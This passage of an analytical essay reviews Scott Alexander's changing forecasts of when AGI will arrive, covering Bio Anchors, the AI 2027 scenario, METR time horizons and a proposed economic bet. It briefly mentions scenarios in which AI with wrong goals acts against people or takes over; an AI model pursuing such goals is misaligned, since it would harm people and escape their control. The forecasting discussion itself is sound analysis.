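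Averaging is a sensible policy for someone who disclaims expertise, but it works best when the forecasters are independent, and these were not. Alexander himself noted that Metaculus users might have read Cotra. The forecasts were also about different things. Metaculus asked about an AI that could pass a particular set of tests, Cotra about an economic transformation, and Grace about machines that beat people at every task. And if forecasters do tend to choose whatever number of years sounds reasonable, an average of their forecasts will have the same fault.

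### Ten to forty years

In 2023 Alexander examined his sources more critically in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. When he wrote it, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones in Grace's repeat survey of summer 2022, all of them earlier than the experts' median forecast. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027.

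Respondents may have given future dates for milestones already reached because they assumed a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. But that wouldn't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they put four to ten years away and ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. The experts in 2016, by contrast, had been too early about as often as too late. Alexander suspected that respondents had an idea of how far away a moderately hard problem should sound, and gave the same distance whenever anyone asked. The dates partly supported him, since the forecast for the typical milestone moved three years later over the six years between surveys, half of what a constant distance would have produced.

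Metaculus had the opposite problem. The forecast on its easier question about general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, climbed most of the way back, and then dropped sharply again around April 2022. People usually attributed the second drop to Google's PaLM, which showed that scaling still worked. Forecasters defended the change by saying PaLM had removed some uncertainty, but Alexander thought it had only confirmed what everybody was already thinking. ChatGPT and GPT-4 astonished the public but barely changed the forecast. If the 2023 estimate was right, the one from three years earlier was 25 years off.

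In 2022 Cotra also moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had corrected some inputs, such as the cost of computing. She had also lowered her threshold for what counted as transformative, so the two dates don't describe quite the same event. Alexander approved of updating on evidence, but he had hoped that an explicit model would keep people from changing their forecasts with each year's news.

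Alexander criticized all three forecasts but still relied on them. He wrote that civilization should assume AI able to do anything people can do will arrive in 10 to 40 years (2033 to 2063, counting from 2023), "with a wide range for error in either direction". He did not give a probability for the range. He argued that poor forecasts are better than none, and that people who hear "we don't know" take it as permission to believe what they already wanted to, whether that is that AI must be far off or that it must be close. He also warned against shifting the range to correct for the forecasters' supposed bias, since they had already considered their biases and each side notices only the other's.

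This last piece of advice is doubtful. Alexander observed that all three sources had come to expect AI sooner over the previous three years. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably revising too little each time. That was a reason to lean towards the early end without accusing anybody of falling for hype.

### What happened to Bio Anchors

Alexander revisited Cotra's report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought she had been right about most of the hard parts, including that AI would keep improving with computing power and that companies would build giant data centres. But he no longer found AGI in the 2050s plausible.

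By then there was a newer version of the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, had added recursive self-improvement. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of both models with data from the research group Epoch AI. The important quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

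| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

A rough illustration, which is not the output of either model, shows how much this matters. If AGI needs a trillion (10¹²) times more effective compute than the best AI of 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would reach that level in about 22 years (12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6), or 2042. With the same compute requirement, growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it in about 12 years, or 2032.

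Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap. Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a less well-defined problem. Later research suggested the reverse, that progress is fastest on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. In 2022 Alexander correctly assumed faster progress than she had, but his figure was still only about a 1.6-fold improvement a year, and his other edits outweighed the change.

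Both models also left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI found had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. That growth should end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs don't make economic sense. Unless companies compensate with more chips, growth in effective compute would then slow to a factor of about 7.6 a year.

With Epoch's numbers, Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have got Bio Anchors very close. That correction may not have been enough. In one 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, faster growth moved full automation of the economy from 2040 only to late 2034. Reaching about 2030 also required a much lower estimate of the computing power needed, which was based on a guess that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research.

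Alexander credited some of the critics. Nostalgebraist had argued that the model depended on one or two inputs, and had mentioned almost in passing that the algorithm forecast was flimsy. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected faster algorithmic progress and said that Cotra's range was too narrow because she had used single values for inputs she should have treated as uncertain.

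Alexander was more divided on Yudkowsky. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and progress had been smooth enough to measure. The biggest surprise was that from 2024 models improved greatly by using more computation while answering, but Alexander didn't think this was a large enough break to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond that level, though with new training methods as well as more scale. But Yudkowsky had said that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander agreed that this was basically right.

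A critic on LessWrong thought that this was far too generous to Cotra. The critic argued that averaging estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but not if the process that produces them is unconnected to reality, and that a calculation dominated by nematodes should have been a warning. Alexander defended the average by saying that the extreme estimates cancel out and the sensible one in the middle gives nearly the same date. The critic compared this to keeping an economist whose forecasts include the Second Coming and an alien landing because the two balance. The critic also argued that computing at answer time was just the sort of change Yudkowsky had meant, since AI had improved a great deal without the usual jump in training.

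David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, raised another problem. To judge how far AI lagged behind the brain, Cotra had used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These provide very little information about the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, part of her forecast would have moved forward with the year she wrote it, as Platt's Law predicts. Such comparisons were one of the two things that had most persuaded Alexander in 2022, and he asked his readers whether everybody had missed the problem.

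## AI 2027 and his own later dates, 2025 onward

In October 2024 Alexander began volunteering part-time for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo had founded after leaving OpenAI. The group was making an AI forecast, whereas Alexander had mostly read and averaged such forecasts before he joined.

Alexander joined partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo had written a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", describing the next five years of AI, and Alexander thought it had turned out almost entirely right. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports in 2024 and AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander granted that the group might not be so lucky a second time.

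### Whose date is 2027?

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, by early 2028. It automates most of the economy by about 2029. If it has the wrong goals, it could act against people as early as 2030.

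Alexander did some of the writing and publicity for AI 2027, and said he couldn't take credit for the forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues list him as a volunteer who rewrote their material in an engaging style. When he and Kokotajlo went on Patel's podcast, he compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to discuss a famine. He told Patel that one aim was simply to have a concrete scenario, because company leaders kept saying AGI was three years away and people who had only seen chatbots thought this was crazy.

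AI 2027 used an earlier date than Alexander's own estimate. While the group was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that starts when AI speeds up AI research, moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal date, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander wrote that other members of the team, including him, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" and also expected slower automation.

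In June 2026, Alexander reminded readers that he had said at the time there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". That remark isn't in his post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, but the launch post gives the same odds. It suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance that events go at least that fast.

### From human level to superintelligence in a year

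The scenario moves fast mostly because of an argument that Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect computing power to limit how fast AI improves, and regulations and the time it takes to build factories to limit how fast it changes the economy. If both limits hold, the change takes decades, as AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again.

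Kokotajlo's group thinks AI can get around the first limit by recursive self-improvement. About half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If AIs doing the research could make algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times its usual speed (10 × ½), even with no new chips.

One objection is that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. A million brilliant researchers sharing one data centre would spend most of their time waiting to use it. The group partly agreed, but argued that researchers who think faster must get something more out of the same experiments. It also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The group expected these small gains to compound, and calculated that they would lead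 to superintelligence in about a year.

The argument relies heavily on the word "somewhat", and the researchers were guessing about helpers they didn't have. Alexander still counted it among the arguments that had changed his views.

He was more sceptical about the rapid automation that came next. The group's precedent was Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. The group reasoned that if 1940s bureaucrats could do that in three years, superintelligence could do the equivalent in one. Alexander remained unconvinced, though he admitted that he had only "vague heuristics" to set against this argument.

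### The June 2026 list

After somebody misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, Alexander set them all out in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He estimated when AI would meet his standard for AGI, 90% of knowledge work, and how long several later developments would take.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Time from AGI to AI obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
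| Time from AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
| Time from AGI to AI that could produce a century of technology in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

If these numbers are right, AI will probably be smarter than any person before most offices have finished adopting AI that is as good as their staff. Alexander puts the gap at four years because chess and Go programs went from beating professionals to beating everyone in a few years, and in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level about as fast. In 2017 he had accepted a scale on which progress from village idiot to Einstein took 75 years.

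His dates assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Elsewhere in the list, he gives 40% odds to a sound pause agreement between the US and China before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, and he thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. Some of those pauses, though not all, would come before AGI, so the dates he expects in practice should be later than the ones in the table.

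Alexander also described a "modal scenario", in which AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. This fits badly with his percentages. He was writing in June 2026, so his first 25% covers at most the eighteen months through 2027, while his next 25% covers the seven years from 2028 through 2034. Either 2026 or 2027 must therefore have at least a 12.5% chance, and 2031 could be the most likely year only if it had more than half of the second 25%. He probably didn't mean that, and it makes more sense to read 2031 as the date in the story he finds most natural.

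### Had he changed his mind?

Alexander added a note saying that he hadn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, and quoted his 2025 remarks as proof.

Alexander has a decent case for the fast end of his range. In 2025 he gave the AI 2027 scenario about a 20% chance, and a year later he gave AGI by 2027 a 25% chance. But the scenario also requires superintelligence by early 2028, and he gave only a 25% chance that AI would surpass the top geniuses within a year of AGI. The chance of both would be about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) if the two were unrelated, and 25% if early AGI always led to a fast takeoff. So he can keep his 20% only if he thinks early AGI would nearly always lead to a fast takeoff. That is reasonable, since fast recursive self-improvement would cause both.

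The median, 2034, is harder to defend, because it isn't really in the early 2030s, let alone the late 2020s. Alexander could point out that his 2025 phrase covered several people, and that his own date may have been the latest. He could also say that it referred to the intelligence explosion. Coding agents could start that explosion while AI was still bad at many other jobs, so somebody could consistently expect it to start in 2032 and AGI, by his 2026 definition, to arrive in 2034. But if he meant the end of the explosion, when superintelligence arrives, his comparable 2026 date is about 2038 (a rough estimate that adds the median gap of four years to 2034), and his forecast had moved later by five years or more.

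The 2025 wording is too loose to show whether he moved his estimate a few years later or just started dating a different event. But he also described the *AI 2027* timeline as "slightly faster than my median", and seven years is more than "slightly" usually means.

### Why he sides with Lifland

By June 2026 the AI Futures Project's own timelines were longer than the scenario's, and Alexander mostly deferred to them. Where its members disagreed, he sided with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard and whose dates were later than Kokotajlo's. He gave three reasons: he tended to agree with Lifland's worldview in conversation, Kokotajlo's dates seemed to require a multi-step argument about computing power that he couldn't entirely follow, and he had what he called "cowardly Outside View reasons". Taking the outside view means judging a prediction by how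 similar predictions usually turn out, whatever its details.

Only the second of these is about AI. Not following an argument is a fair reason to give it less weight, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028. If better algorithms depend heavily on experiments, the shortage will slow progress in both computing power and algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that it won't slow algorithms much. Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power to support it. Progress could fizzle out or "go vertical".

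The outside view has also become a weaker reason to favor later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. For the most part, only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Stretching the "three years" that Alexander mentioned to Patel in the same proportion gives AGI between 2028 and 2034. There is no strong reason to trust that ratio over several years, but the calculation shows that someone can discount the companies' claims quite heavily and still expect AGI no later than Alexander's median.

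### Time horizons

Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer quantum physics problems that would defeat most office workers. He thinks it is held back because it gets confused, shows little initiative, makes things up and doesn't understand its own situation well. He therefore relies most on evidence from the time horizon, a measurement by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, often 50%.

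Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. It doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires eight doublings, which would take about four and a half years at the historical rate and about three at the 2025 rate. Alexander said that, on the trend, AI would surpass human performance near the early end of his schedule.

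His median is later because the trend may be an incomplete guide. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a job may require more than completing long tasks. Alexander listed several possible obstacles. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where it has less to learn from. It might also need to keep learning on the job, as people do, and written notes to itself might be a poor substitute.

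Some of his readers doubted that agents had come far. In early 2026 one of them, commenting on Astral Codex Ten about the *AI 2027* team's grading of its own predictions for 2025, wrote that only the trivial ones were good. The commenter said that everyone had known coding agents were coming, and that these still mostly automated drudgery under constant human supervision. Another reader replied that the arrival of coding agents hadn't been at all obvious in 2024. The complaint about drudgery was soon out of date. Alexander (2026) noted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that by October an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

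In November a new METR report led many people to reconsider their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with Bio Anchors, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Many others remained sceptical. The AI Futures Project also updated its timelines, which matters for Alexander because deferring to the group's current dates means changing his own when the group does.

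### The people who expect it later

Alexander called the researchers at Epoch AI the smartest people he knew of with late timelines, but he couldn't work out why they didn't expect recursive self-improvement or strong superintelligence any time soon. He first wrote that their case seemed to rest mostly on diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through the economy. After someone from Epoch told him this was wrong, he added a note promising to look into it. His response to Epoch may therefore address an argument that Epoch doesn't make.

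In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Alexander agrees that diffusion is hard, but he estimated ten years for AGI, half the time personal computers took to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most of them. He chose the shorter time because AI has spread faster than the PC so far, and because AGI could do much of the work of installing itself, such as running the IT department and training the staff. His main reason for thinking it could take longer is regulation, though he noted that regulation had delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

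Alexander gives an even chance that adoption will take more than a decade, which isn't far from the sceptics' view. The bigger disagreement is over whether AI can keep improving while the rest of the world catches up. Alexander sees some merit in the argument that it can't, because new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the last generation of it. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence will fit a century of progress into one year. But he also pointed out that people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC, so the pace of progress can change a great deal.

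Alexander responded to the "Normal Technology" position mostly by allowing that it might be right. He gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, partly because some smart people think such dates are possible. This is modest, but it means that none of their particular arguments moved his estimate.

### Betting on the economy

In February 2026 Fredrik deBoer, a writer who thinks the claims about AI are wildly inflated, offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would cause no meaningful economic disruption within three years, with a payout date of 14 February 2029. According to a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer chose economic statistics to settle the bet because terms like AGI have no scientific definition and let people change the criteria later.

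DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on the play-money prediction site Manifold, reproduces them. They include a limit of 18% on unemployment. Real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, which allows growth of up to about 10.5% a year. Productivity growth, which was 2.7% in 2025, must not exceed 8% in any year. Employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%, and no occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half its jobs.

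Most of these limits are so wide that deBoer could win even during a depression. But if the last one covers narrow occupations, he could lose because AI had replaced interpreters and translators but left all other work unchanged. In February 2026, bettors gave him a 61% chance of winning.

According to deBoer in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander answered by proposing ten years. DeBoer thought this was the familiar trick of making an extravagant claim and retreating to an easier one when challenged. The two had not agreed on terms when deBoer gave the interview.

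The accusation doesn't fit Alexander very well. He had written in 2025 that he expected slower automation than the scenario describes, and in June 2026 he gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work within three years of AGI. So even if AGI had arrived on the day deBoer made his offer, Alexander would have thought it unlikely that AI would be doing that much by the payout date. Because the bet requires companies to adopt AI by 2029, as well as AI to become capable, deBoer could win even if AGI arrived in 2027.

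The same problem came up after Alexander published his list. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if AGI really came by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet $3,000 against Alexander's $1,000. Alexander would break even on that bet if the chance of a collapse were 25%. But he had given 25% to AI being able to do the jobs, and his own numbers implied a much lower chance that people would lose them so soon.

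### Since June 2026

In his October letter to Pinker, a psychologist who had doubted in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially", Alexander returned to the question of whether AI will overtake people. He wrote that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last, and that "at some point" one will be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. His argument in 2015 was similar, but he now has seven years of language models to cite as evidence.

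Alexander (2026) was more specific in November, reporting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these systems were specialised. General models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind, and he predicted that they would match top humans by the end of 2026. He wrote that nobody yet knew how far the skill carried over to less traditional questions. The arrival date of AGI is surely one of those.
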